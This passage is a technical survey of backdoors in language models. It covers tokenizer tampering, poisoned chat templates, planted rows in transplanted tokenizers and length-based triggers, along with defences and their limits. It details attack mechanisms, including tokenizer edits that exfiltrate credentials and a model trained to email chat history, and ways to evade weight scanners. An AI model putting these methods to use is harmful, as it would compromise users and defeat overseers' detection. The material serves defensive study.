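Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, replaced a model's tokenizer with a doctored one and left every weight alone. They tried two kinds of change. A swap exchanges the ID of a trigger word with the ID of another word. An insertion keeps the trigger but makes the tokenizer add an extra word beside it, so that the model reads a name with an insult attached, for example. They tested three models on each of three tasks:

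| Task | Attack success, swap | Largest loss on clean data | Attack success, insertion | Largest loss on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 78–87% | 1.2 points (AUC) | 70–97% | 4.5 points (AUC) |
| Finding names in news text | 100% | 0.2 points (F1) | 80–92% | 4.3 points (F1) |
| English–German translation | 100% | 0 (BLEU) | 100% | 0 (BLEU) |

AUC, F1 and BLEU are the usual quality scores for these tasks. For translation, the clean data contained none of the trigger words.

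The perfect score for swaps in the name task is less impressive than it looks, because the attack succeeds if the model misses a name such as "Reuters", and after the swap the model never receives that name. Sentiment is harder to control, because the rest of a review can outweigh one reversed adjective. A tokenizer attack can also use only the vectors of real words, whereas Yang and colleagues edited an embedding row. The sentiment figures may also be imprecise, since every success rate for SST-2 is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that only 32 test sentences contained a trigger.

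Insertions did more damage to clean text because they rely on new word fragments, which the tokenizer also uses to split harmless words. Ordinary sentences then produce different token IDs, which a defender can look for.

Comparing the tokenizer with the original is simpler than either of the two defences Huang and colleagues discuss. One is to require publishers to prove their identity. The other is to test every uploaded model for triggers, which they consider expensive and not guaranteed to work.

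An attacker can change the token mapping without publishing a model. NVIDIA points out that software often loads the tokenizer from a local cache, so anyone who can write to that folder can alter it. A script that runs when a programmer opens a notebook could also make the change, as could a compromised step in building a software container. One tokenizer may serve hundreds of derived models, and developers who retrain a model usually leave its tokenizer unchanged.

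### Changing what comes out

*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), released in May 2026 by the AI security company HiddenLayer, showed that an attacker can alter a model's output as it is decoded into text. Each of three demonstrations changed a single string in the tokenizer file of Microsoft's Phi-4. The first sent every web address that the model wrote through the attacker's server. The second replaced a harmless system command with one that deletes a file. The third added to every tool call a hidden second action that copied passwords and access keys to the attacker.

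In all three cases the network produced the correct IDs, so no method that cleans or retrains weights could have helped. The altered string took effect whenever the model output the token, with no trigger in the user's text, so the word "backdoor" fits less well here than it does for Huang and colleagues' attack. The disclosure gives no success rates, but the mechanism is deterministic, and the main uncertainty is how often the model outputs the chosen token.

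According to Divyanshu, the attack works in the common file formats SafeTensors, ONNX and GGUF. SafeTensors and ONNX models keep the vocabulary in a separate text file, while a GGUF file holds the vocabulary and the weights together. Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so a model derived from a tampered one inherits the change. Divyanshu advises inspecting all the files that come with a model, verifying their integrity before deployment and using signatures that cover the complete package.

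Hugging Face, which hosts most of these models, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Hugging Face Packages Weaponized With a Single File Tweak* (Culafi, 2026), an article on the news site Dark Reading. The company does not seem to have announced a specific countermeasure since. Culafi adds that the attack affects only models that people run from local files, not those that Hugging Face runs for its customers. Kasimir Schulz, HiddenLayer's director of security research, told Culafi that no free public scanner existed for the problem. HiddenLayer sells security products, so it has an interest in saying this, but *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) also describes existing scanners as focused on malicious code and weights.

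At least one scanner, Layerfault, may be in development. A public test set for it, *tokenizer security suite*, contains clean and manipulated tokenizers, but the test set's maintainers list all the relevant detection rules as unconfirmed candidates. Those rules cover hidden prompts and the markers that separate speakers, and none of their names refers to ordinary words like "deny".

Safety labels on the platform can be falsely reassuring. The file page for The Inference Loop's *vektor-guard-v1*, a model that detects malicious prompts, shows the tokenizer file as "Safe" but too large to display. If the label reflects only a search for malware, it doesn't show whether each word has the right ID.

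### Vocabulary rebuilt inside another model

Developers sometimes want a model to use another model's vocabulary, for instance before they merge the two. The recipient then needs embedding rows for tokens it has never had. Copying the donor's rows would be useless, because the columns mean different things in the two models and may differ in number. Tokenizer transplantation solves this with the tokens that both models share. It expresses the donor's row for a new token as a weighted sum of the donor's rows for shared tokens, then applies the same weights to the recipient's rows:

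$$x_{\text{donor}} \approx \sum_j \beta_j\, a_j^{\text{donor}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_{\text{recipient}} = \sum_j \beta_j\, a_j^{\text{recipient}}$$

Here *aⱼ* is the row of shared token *j* and *βⱼ* is its weight.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, found that one set of weights can give a harmless row in the donor and a harmful one in the recipient. An invented example with two shared tokens and weights of 3 and −3 shows how:

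| | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Row of the first shared token | (0.5, 0.4) | (1.0, 0.2) |
| Row of the second shared token | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Row of the new token | (0.0, 0.3) | (2.7, 0.0) |
| Output score when *h* is (1, 0) | 0.0 | 2.7 |

The score is the dot product of the row with *h*, the last layer's vector. The two shared tokens have the same first number in the donor, so it cancels out there but not in the recipient. If *h* usually points in this direction in both models, the donor will hardly ever output the new token, while the recipient will output it all the time. The attacker also chooses the token's text, which could be an insult, a hidden tag or nonsense that ruins the answer.

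Liu and colleagues first tested all 20 donor–recipient pairs among five small models. In ten pairs, the planted token appeared in at least half of the recipient's answers on one or more of three prompt sets, and in no more than 5% of the donor's on any set. The attack did better with Gemma-2-2B as the donor and 13 recipients from five model families. The token appeared in over 99% of answers on average in eight recipients and over 68% in ten, but never in more than 3% of the donor's. The attacker needed a different planted row for each recipient.

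Checking the donor's vectors doesn't help much. The planted rows scored in the middle of the normal range on a test for geometric outliers, and Magikarp, a scanner for suspicious tokens, missed them in all 20 pairs. Repairs after the transplant were also unreliable. Fine-tuning suppressed the token mainly on prompts similar to the training data, and the recipient still produced it more than 87% of the time on Wikipedia passages. Merging the model with a clean one left the planted row unchanged.

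The decisive check therefore has to run in the recipient model, after the transplant and before deployment. Liu and colleagues recommend quarantining or testing the rebuilt rows at this stage. A simple test is to generate answers to varied prompts and count how often each new token appears. With 100 prompts, this test has less than a 1% chance of missing a token that appears in 5% of answers.

Checking the vocabulary earlier can also help. The attack adds an entry to the donor's tokenizer, so comparing that tokenizer with the official version would reveal the added token. This fails if the donor's publisher is the attacker, or if the donor is a modified model with many legitimate additions.

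### Two strings with one ID

In a sound vocabulary, each string has its own ID. NVIDIA notes that common software doesn't enforce this. In its example, the attacker gives "deny" the ID 3499, which belongs to "allow" in BERT. This leaves 9772, the original ID of "deny", without a string.

The toy vocabulary of five tokens shows which checks would notice. The second column of IDs has this fault, while in the third the attacker has exchanged the two IDs:

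| String | Official ID | Shared ID | Swapped IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| deny | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| unauthorized | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| users | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With either fault, the model reads "deny all unauthorized users" as if it began with "allow".

Counting is enough to find the shared ID, because there are five strings but only four different IDs. A round trip, which encodes a text and decodes the result, also finds it. The software can decode 0 as "allow" or "deny", but not both, so one of the two words comes back wrong. The test text has to contain both words, since the defender can't know in advance which one will come back wrong.

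The swap passes both tests. The vocabulary has five strings and five IDs, and the tokenizer decodes 0 as "deny", so the user's sentence comes back unchanged. Only a comparison with the official IDs reveals the swap.

A swap can cancel itself out. Suppose an assistant reads "allow" where the user typed "deny", and writes "allow" in its command to the access system. The tokenizer decodes this as "deny", so the system does what the user wanted. The swap does harm when the output doesn't use the swapped words. A classifier outputs a label and a translator writes in another language, which may be why Huang and colleagues' swaps worked so well in those settings.

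### What each check proves

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file is identical to the one the publisher hashed | A file that was bad when the publisher hashed it |
| Signature on the whole package | A known signer approved these files, and nobody has changed them since | Tampering before the signature |
| One-to-one mapping | No two strings in the vocabulary share an ID | Swapped IDs and altered strings |
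| Comparison with the official vocabulary | Every token has its official spelling and ID | Changes to the rules for splitting text |
| Round trip | The test text comes back as expected | Swapped IDs, and words missing from the test text |
| Encoding the same text with the official tokenizer | The test text gets the official IDs | Words missing from the test text |

The first two checks cover the complete file, including the splitting rules, and take almost no effort. But they can fail if the reference comes from an untrustworthy source. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that copied the description of an OpenAI model almost word for word and delivered malware. It showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the number. A victim who checked the download against a hash from that same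 page would have found a match.

Even when the publisher is genuine, a hash from the same platform as the file isn't fully independent, because someone who breaks into the platform could change both. Intruders got into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, although SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the company found no evidence of changes to public models.

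Signatures deal with this by tying the files to the publisher's identity. Holmes describes an open-source tool, model-transparency, that signs a list of all the files in a model package and records who signed it, when and from which build process. The user's system verifies the signature before loading the model and does not start if verification fails. Holmes says NVIDIA's model registry already uses this technology, but adoption elsewhere is inconsistent. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also recommends signatures and hashes against tokenizer manipulation, along with a record of each model's components.

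Model developers usually release full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them to smaller GGUF files. The developer's hash won't match a converted file, but the conversion should leave the vocabulary unchanged. A defender can therefore extract the vocabulary and compare it with the official one, token by token. For BERT this means 30,522 comparisons, which take a computer well under a second.

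The comparison should cover the encoding of every official string and the decoding of every ID. Decoding every ID would expose the strings that Divyanshu altered. Encoding text and then decoding the result could miss them, because the tokenizer may build the original text from smaller tokens, which decode correctly.

A round trip also raises false alarms. The BERT version in NVIDIA's example ignores capitals, so "Deny" comes back as "deny" even without tampering. The defender should therefore compare the result with the official tokenizer's rather than with the original text.

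This merging of spellings causes problems even in tokenizers that nobody has tampered with. Some IDs are reserved for markers of where a user's message begins or ends, and users shouldn't be able to produce them by typing. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) generated 16,415 altered spellings of these markers, using different capitals, invisible characters, full-width letters and similar changes. Without a defence, 27.3% of them still produced a reserved ID. A protective setting reduced this to 5.1% overall, but only to 18.3% for one model, Qwen3.8-27B. So a vocabulary can pass the one-to-one check and match the official version while different inputs still produce the same reserved ID.

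A tokenizer file that passes a check at download can still change before the model loads it, or the software may read a different cache folder. NVIDIA therefore recommends checking integrity at run time. One way is to encode a fixed set of sentences after the tokenizer has loaded and compare the IDs with a stored list. NVIDIA also recommends token-level logging. In the swap example, a text log would show "deny" as the input, while a log of the token IDs would show 0 where there should be a 2.

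### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the format a model expects, with markers for the user, the assistant and the operator's instructions. It is distributed with the tokenizer and runs before it. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates so that they added a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a certain phrase.

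In one test, the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy across 18 models fell from 89.6% to 14.8% with the trigger and stayed close to normal without it. In another test, the models included the attacker's web address in 90% of answers when told to make it visible and in 67% when told to encode it.

This backdoor is not a token-mapping backdoor, because every word, including those in the hidden instruction, gets its correct ID and vector. Restoring the trigger's original ID and row would change nothing, because the template adds the instruction before the tokenizer runs. All the vocabulary checks would pass, as would a comparison of the embedding tables.

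A signature on the whole package would still cover the template. Without one, Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing the template line by line with the official version, which would reveal their change as fewer than ten extra lines. But many organisations customise templates for good reasons, so most differences would be harmless. By contrast, there is rarely a good reason to give an existing word in a vocabulary a new ID, so even a single mismatch deserves an explanation.

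Fogel and colleagues also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face. Its scans, which look for malware and unsafe code, did not flag the models because the altered templates contained neither. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had not committed to a fix when the paper appeared. A token log would help here too, because the hidden instruction has to pass through the tokenizer. The instruction would appear in the log as a block of token IDs for text that neither the user nor the operator had written, but only in conversations that contained the trigger.

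## Backdoors that leave the embedding table unchanged

Khilar trained a backdoor into a model with its embedding table frozen, which shows that a model can pass every check on its tokenizer and embedding table and still contain a working backdoor. Other backdoors depend on both the table and the later layers. For these, the defender needs to know how much of the backdoor they would remove by cleaning the table.

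### Swapping the tables

One way to find out is to take a backdoored model and a clean one built from the same original weights, and exchange their embedding tables. This produces two hybrids. One combines the suspect table with clean later layers, and the other combines the clean table with suspect later layers. The researcher then gives both hybrids inputs that contain the trigger:

| Suspect table, clean layers | Clean table, suspect layers | What the backdoor needs | Token-mapping backdoor? |
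|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves | Normal | The table | Yes |
| Normal | Normal | Both parts | Yes |
| Normal | Misbehaves | The later layers | No |
| Misbehaves | Misbehaves | Either part alone | No |

Yang and colleagues' one-row edit needs only the table, because they left the later layers alone.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, ran this experiment on their own attack. They trained BERT so that any text containing a trigger produced a fixed final vector at the opening marker, such as a vector of all ones. A classifier built on this BERT receives almost the same input for every triggered text, so it gives them all the same label, whatever the task is. (The POR attacks that BTU failed to stop in the *Patronus* tests are versions of this one.)

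The model had nine triggers, including "uw", "Descartes" and "Don Quixote". Shen and colleagues ran 200 clean and 200 triggered texts through the two original models and the two hybrids, and compared the final vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The triggered texts gave a clear result:

| Hybrid | Similarity to the backdoored model | Similarity to the clean model |
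|---|---|---|
| Backdoored table, clean layers | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| Clean table, backdoored layers | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Restoring the whole table therefore left the backdoor intact. Shen and colleagues measured vectors rather than attack success, but a classifier that receives the same vector will almost certainly choose the same label. The backdoor didn't depend on changes to the table, even though they had let the table change during training.

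The attention scores suggest how the later layers recognise the trigger. BERT's tokenizer splits "uw" into "u" and "##w". In the backdoored model, "u" attended to "##w" in the first three layers, and the opening marker then attended strongly to "u" in layers 7 to 12. Inserting "u" alone never produced the fixed vector, even when repeated. The model had learned to recognise two ordinary word pieces together, so inspecting either piece's row in the embedding table would not reveal the trigger.

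In *Apple of Sodom*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) did the same swap on BadCSE, an attack on models that summarise a whole sentence as one vector. Triggered texts formed two clusters, one from the two models with backdoored later layers and one from the two with clean later layers. Whether the embedding table was clean or backdoored made no visible difference. The only published evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can't rule out a small contribution from the table because the plotting method keeps similar points together but distorts distances.

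Both attacks train BERT to produce an abnormal final vector, so their matching results are weak evidence about other designs. The embedding table should matter more in Kurita and colleagues' attack, which starts by replacing rows of it, but neither group tested that. The swap also does little to help a defender who has downloaded a suspicious model, because both hybrids behave normally on inputs without the trigger.

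### Early feed-forward layers

The swap treats everything after the embedding table as one block. Each transformer layer in that block contains attention and a feed-forward part, which processes the vector at each position separately. Lamparth and Reuel (2023) examined the components inside the block in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, on text in which 3% of the samples linked a three-word phrase to toxic language.

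They then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average output on inputs without the trigger. If the backdoor weakened, that component had contributed to it. They measured the backdoor by the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigned to the model's responses to triggered prompts:

| Component replaced | Average probability of toxicity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
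| Feed-forward part of layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 | 0.13–0.19 |
| Feed-forward part of layer 5, 7 or 8 | 0.25–0.30 |
| Attention in any one of layers 2 to 8 | 0.23–0.29 |

Replacing components in layers 9 to 24 made no significant difference. Replacing either part of the first layer made the model's language incoherent, so those results can't be interpreted.

Lamparth and Reuel conclude that the early feed-forward parts matter most, in combination with the embeddings. Their evidence for the embeddings is weaker. In a three-layer toy model, the strongest backdoors appeared when training could change only the embeddings and the first feed-forward part. They also tried to plant a backdoor by hand in a clean GPT-2 Medium. Replacing two feed-forward parts raised the toxicity score from 0.00 to 0.03, and also editing the trigger words' embedding rows raised it to 0.06, so both backdoors were very weak.

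They also tested freezing parts of the model as a defence during training on poisoned text. Freezing the table and two early feed-forward parts lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.10, and freezing a single feed-forward part lowered it to between 0.12 and 0.14. They didn't freeze the table alone, so its own contribution is unknown. Freezing layer 16 or 22 worked slightly better than freezing layer 2, even though the late layers contributed nothing to the original backdoor. Freezing any part affects what the whole model can learn, so it is a poor way to locate a backdoor.

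Lamparth and Reuel caution that their findings may not hold for stronger backdoors or larger models.

### Searching for a vector that sets off the backdoor

A defender who can't find the trigger in the embedding table can search for an input that makes the model misbehave, a method called trigger inversion. For an image classifier, the defender adjusts the pixels a little at a time until every image falls into the same class. This doesn't work directly for text, because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually.

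PICCOLO, a method for text classifiers, gets around this by searching over mixtures of words. Wei, Meng and colleagues, in *LMSanitator*, explain that it replaces the tokenizer and embedding table with an equivalent component that accepts a probability for each word. In the toy table, an input that is 70% "deny" and 30% "allow" would have the vector

$$0.7 \times (0.9, -0.4, 0.1) + 0.3 \times (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) = (0.87, -0.13, 0.10)$$

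PICCOLO adjusts word probabilities until the model assigns many different sentences to one class. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words with the highest probabilities.

This search needs a target class, but a pre-trained model like Shen and colleagues' has no classes yet. When Wei and colleagues tried PICCOLO on backdoors of this kind, it rarely converged on a trigger. Their method, LMSanitator, looks for the abnormal output instead of the trigger word. It relies on the fact that a trigger in these attacks changes the model's output greatly and makes the outputs for different sentences almost identical.

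The defender inserts a few adjustable vectors into clean sentences after the table lookup and keeps all the model's weights frozen. Gradient descent then adjusts these vectors to push the outputs away from their normal values and towards one another. If this succeeds, the defender records the output as a suspected attack vector and starts again from different values, with a penalty for finding the same output twice. In one large model with a single backdoor, only about one attempt in 20 succeeded, so the defender needs to repeat the search.

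A clean model can also give strange outputs if the inserted vectors are extreme enough. LMSanitator therefore discards any result that depends on numbers outside the embedding table's range. It also discards results where the outputs for different sentences stayed far apart.

Wei and colleagues tested 960 models, half of them backdoored, and classified 92.8% correctly. In a more thorough search of 42 backdoored models, they found 239 of 252 planted backdoors. The defender needs only clean sentences (2,000 in these tests), not a trusted copy of the model.

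A defender who knows the abnormal output can watch for it while the model runs. LMSanitator compares the signs of the numbers in each output with the signs in the recorded vector, and raises an alarm if at least about 80% match. If a clean output's signs are random, about half should match by chance. After an alarm, it removes words from the prompt, first one at a time and then in longer groups, until the output looks normal again. This reduced the attack success rate to 1% or less in most tests. The comparison depends on the model's weights not changing after the search, so Wei and colleagues designed it for systems that adapt a frozen model by adding a small set of trainable vectors.

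All three attacks in these tests map triggered texts to a fixed output. One version of BadCSE instead reverses each triggered sentence's usual vector. The vectors of two different sentences are then as far apart with the trigger as without it, so LMSanitator's search for a shared output would probably fail.

Backdoors are even harder to find in models that generate text. Khilar cites a competition in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers in one family of models, roughly the same as sampling random sentences would. Khilar also cites a newer method that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, after trying 510 different settings for generating text.

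### Ranking tokens by the weight changes

Trigger inversion requires the defender to run a model they don't trust. Khilar's method avoids this by using only the model's weights. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a word, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that word more than others.

For each weight matrix in the scan, the defender subtracts the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model to get the difference Δ*W*. They multiply Δ*W* by the vector *xₖ* that token *k* would have on entering that layer, and measure the length of the result:

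$$\sigma_k = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

A large value means the two models process this token differently. The token's row in the embedding table is the right input only for the first layer, because each layer changes the vector before passing it on. Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model on every token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and records the average vector that reaches each layer. This takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the defender can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base.

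The raw values are misleading, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the training data contains. Two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78 in their raw values. The clean-model baseline described earlier corrects for this, using each token's mean μ*ₖ* and standard deviation *sₖ* over pairs of clean models:

$$z_k = \frac{\sigma_k - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

As an example, take the toy table and a Δ*W* with a single row, (1, −1, 0). The clean averages and standard deviations are invented:

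| Token | Raw value | Clean average | Standard deviation | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| allow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| all | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 |
| deny | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| unauthorized | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| users | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

"Deny" has by far the largest raw value, but that is normal for "deny". The suspicious token is "all".

The full method scans the attention and feed-forward matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and takes each token's highest *z* across them. It returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

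Khilar fixed these rules in advance and tested them on 14 new backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14. The training data contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", paired with correct answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by finding a phrase that often opened prompts. However, the 14 models shared only six trigger phrases, and Khilar had already used two of them while deciding which layers to scan.

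The evidence comes from one single-author preprint. It covers one synthetic task, questions about capital cities, and the models in its main tests have at most half a billion parameters. The method may not work on models of the sizes people normally deploy. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (guessing would score 0.5).

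### Attackers who know about the ranking

Khilar also tried to defeat the method, with these results for the two main models:

| What the attacker did | Trigger token found |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Froze layers 0–5 while planting the backdoor | 12 of 14 |
| Froze layers 0–5, then trained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Froze layers 0–12, then filled them with unrelated changes | 0 of 16 |
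| Added the defender's statistic to the training objective as a penalty | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths |

Freezing layers 0–12 works because it pushes the backdoor beyond layer 8, where the scan stops. The unrelated changes make the frozen layers look as if ordinary training had altered them. When Khilar took these changes from a clean fine-tuned model, they destroyed the backdoor in four of eight cases. With random noise of the same size, the attack still succeeded every time in all eight models, so an attacker would choose noise.

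Scanning more layers can make the method miss a trigger. On one of these models, it found the trigger when it scanned only layers 14, 16 and 18, but missed it when it scanned layers 0 to 20. Some layers give high values even in clean models, and because the method takes the maximum across layers, those values can hide the evidence in other layers.

The penalty hid the trigger only partly. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the ten scanned components, but the scan missed it because another token had a higher score in a different component. Reporting the top token from each component would have caught the trigger in all eight models. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause, and an attacker could adapt again.

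### Finding the trigger doesn't remove it

After finding triggers, Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base-model value, but the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The scanned weights therefore reveal the trigger word, but the backdoor doesn't depend on them.

The likely reason is that the backdoor is stored redundantly across layers. Khilar restored layers one after another from the start of the network, and had to restore 7, 9 and 15 of them to disable the backdoor in three models. No block of four layers was essential. In one model, the trigger still ranked first after clean training had completely destroyed the backdoor, so a high rank is a reason to test a word but doesn't prove that the word still works as a trigger.

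Knowing the word is still useful. Khilar compared two ways of using it on six backdoors. One was to edit the early layers so that they no longer responded to the token's vector, and the other was simply to delete the token from every prompt:

| Treatment | Average attack success | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | not reported |
| Edit the early layers | 10% | 86% |
| Delete the token from prompts | 5% | 88% |

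The edit works where restoring the weights fails, probably because restored layers still pass the word on normally to layers that react to it. The filter is simpler and did slightly better overall, but it has to run everywhere the model does, while an edit is copied along with the weights. A filter for "ledger" would also remove the word from an accountant's legitimate question.

### When no token is the trigger

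E-PUR, BTU and Khilar's ranking all look for a suspicious token. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used input length as the trigger instead. In one test, the model classified news articles normally up to a certain number of tokens and gave longer ones the attacker's chosen label. Other versions activated only within a range of lengths or at one exact length.

Each of these versions succeeded more than 96% of the time on four models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. Clean accuracy hardly changed. For example, Gemma-3-4B scored 91.0% when backdoored with an exact-length trigger, compared with 91.7% for a clean model. As few as 90 poisoned training examples gave an average attack success rate of 91%.

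The model doesn't count tokens directly. It uses the position information that attention needs to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". To show this, Wen and colleagues kept the text short, at 30 to 60 tokens, and changed only the position numbers. The backdoor was meant to activate at 90 tokens:

| Position numbers | Inputs given the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| Normal (0, 1, 2, …) | 24.2% |
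| All shifted by 80 (80, 81, 82, …) | 24.2% |
| Spacing doubled (0, 2, 4, …) | 81.7% |
| Spacing tripled (0, 3, 6, …) | 100% |

About a quarter of the articles belong to the attacker's chosen class anyway, so 24.2% means that the backdoor was inactive. The trigger was the distance between tokens. Every token kept its correct ID and row, so the vocabulary and embedding table needed no restoring. Khilar's method would still return a top-ranked token for such a model, but that result would be meaningless.

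A length trigger can activate without the attacker doing anything, because conversations grow as people use a model. Wen and colleagues trained one model to email the chat history to an attacker once the conversation was long enough. In simulated conversations, it wrote an email command containing the start of the history in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and 75% of trials above 700. An attacker can also require both a length and a word. Inserting "cf" into short sentences, as in Yang and colleagues' test, would then fail to reveal the backdoor.

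ONION, which deletes words that don't fit, left the attack success rate at 90.5% even at its strictest setting. The small reduction came from shortening some inputs below the threshold, not from removing anything suspicious. BAIT, a scanner that searches for an attacker's target output, didn't flag any of the backdoored models.

Wen and colleagues stress that these length-triggered backdoors aren't inherently undetectable. A defender who suspects one can test the model on similar texts of many lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. A trigger set to one exact length would be easier to miss, although nearby lengths sometimes activate it too.

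### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

For some backdoors, cryptographers have proved that detection from the weights is infeasible. This means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. It also rules out recovering the trigger, because anyone who recovered it could test it and expose the backdoor. Khilar summarises three such results:

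| Proof | Networks covered | What the detector can't overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Two kinds of two-layer network with random features | Mathematical problems that researchers believe have no efficient solution |
| Choudhary and colleagues (2026) | Pre-trained image models | Limits on computing power |
| Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) | A class of deep feed-forward networks | Statistically indistinguishable weights, even with unlimited computing power |

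None of these results covers the text models discussed so far. All three also assume that the attacker constructs the weights rather than just supplying data for someone else's training run. That is realistic for a model from an unknown publisher. If a clean original exists, comparing the files would still show that somebody had changed the weights, but might not show whether the change was a backdoor.

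Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko (2026) that a backdoor created by training on poisoned data can only use a trigger that training is able to learn. Suppose the trigger is any prompt with a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker who writes the weights could build the signature check into the network, but one who supplies examples would need ordinary training to discover the check from signed and unsigned prompts, and there is little reason to expect that it could.

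Kaneko also argues that a defender with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that training can learn. If so, the proofs don't apply to backdoors installed by fine-tuning. But this argument is about what is possible in principle, and existing methods can still fail. The ranking missed all of Khilar's penalised backdoors, which also came from fine-tuning.

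## How weight-level removal works

In weight-level removal, the defender tries to weaken a backdoor without first finding its trigger or the weights that respond to it. The defender changes much of the network and then uses clean examples to restore normal performance. This helps only if the changes damage the backdoor more than the model's useful abilities.

Training on clean data alone is usually too weak to remove a backdoor. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues planted backdoors in SST-2 classifiers by poisoning their training data, then trained the classifiers further on 64 clean sentences. The attack success rate stayed at 100%, because training on sentences without the trigger doesn't penalise the model's response to it.

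### Mixing in the original weights

Fine-mixing replaces a random selection of the suspect model's weights with the original pre-trained ones, then retrains the result. The defender needs a clean copy of the original model, here the official BERT, and a few clean examples. They don't need the trigger, because the selection is random. The mixing rule is

$$w_{\text{mix}} = m \odot w_{\text{suspect}} + (1 - m) \odot w_{\text{pre}}$$

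The mask *m* has a 1 for every weight the defender keeps and a 0 for every weight they replace, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The share of ones is called ρ. (One sentence in the paper describes ρ the other way round, but the formula and the experiments fit only this reading.)

Here is the rule for five invented weights with ρ = 0.2, so that the defender keeps one in five:

| Weight | Pre-trained | Suspect | Mask | Mixed |
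|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

Suppose the backdoor depends on weight 4. This mask happens to reset it, but another random mask would have a 20% chance of keeping it.

Mixing alone greatly reduces accuracy, so the retraining step is essential. For a trigger word on SST-2, a ρ of about 0.2 worked best. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to choose ρ by accuracy, so Zhang, Lyu and colleagues raised it from 0 until the model passed their accuracy threshold.

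Their main results also include E-PUR, which cleans the embedding table separately. Without it, Fine-mixing gave these results on SST-2:

| Trigger | Model the attacker started from | Attack success before | After Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | A finished clean classifier | 100% | 17.1% |
| Word | The official BERT | 100% | 33.3% |
| Sentence | A finished clean classifier | 100% | 37.6% |
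| Sentence | The official BERT | 100% | 20.5% |

The suspect weights were still worth using. The official BERT reached only 76.1% accuracy when the researchers trained it on the same 64 sentences, at least 13 percentage points below the mixed models.

Random selection also works when the trigger is not a word. Fine-mixing with E-PUR cut the success rate of a sentence-structure trigger from 97.5% to 22.1%, while accuracy fell from 91.5% to 89.2%. With ONION, which deletes odd words, the same attack still succeeded 93.0% of the time.

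Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also tried keeping the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning, since those should matter most for the task. Against data-poisoning attacks, this generally did worse than keeping weights at random. In a model trained from the official BERT with a trigger-word backdoor, the attack still succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% for random selection (both with E-PUR). This is probably because the backdoor also changed those weights a lot, so the size of a change doesn't distinguish the backdoor from the task.

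### Choosing which weights to reset

Fine-purifying, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, looks for weights that changed more than learning the task would account for. The defender needs clean weights from the same kind of model and some clean examples (eight per class in the experiments).

The method relies on a theory of how training moves weights. A weight's expected squared change should be proportional to the curvature of the loss along that weight, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the weight changes. The defender can't compute the curvature on the attacker's data, so they estimate it on clean data. For weight *i* with change δ*ᵢ* and curvature *Hᵢ*, the indicator is

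$$r_i = \frac{\delta_i^2}{H_i}$$

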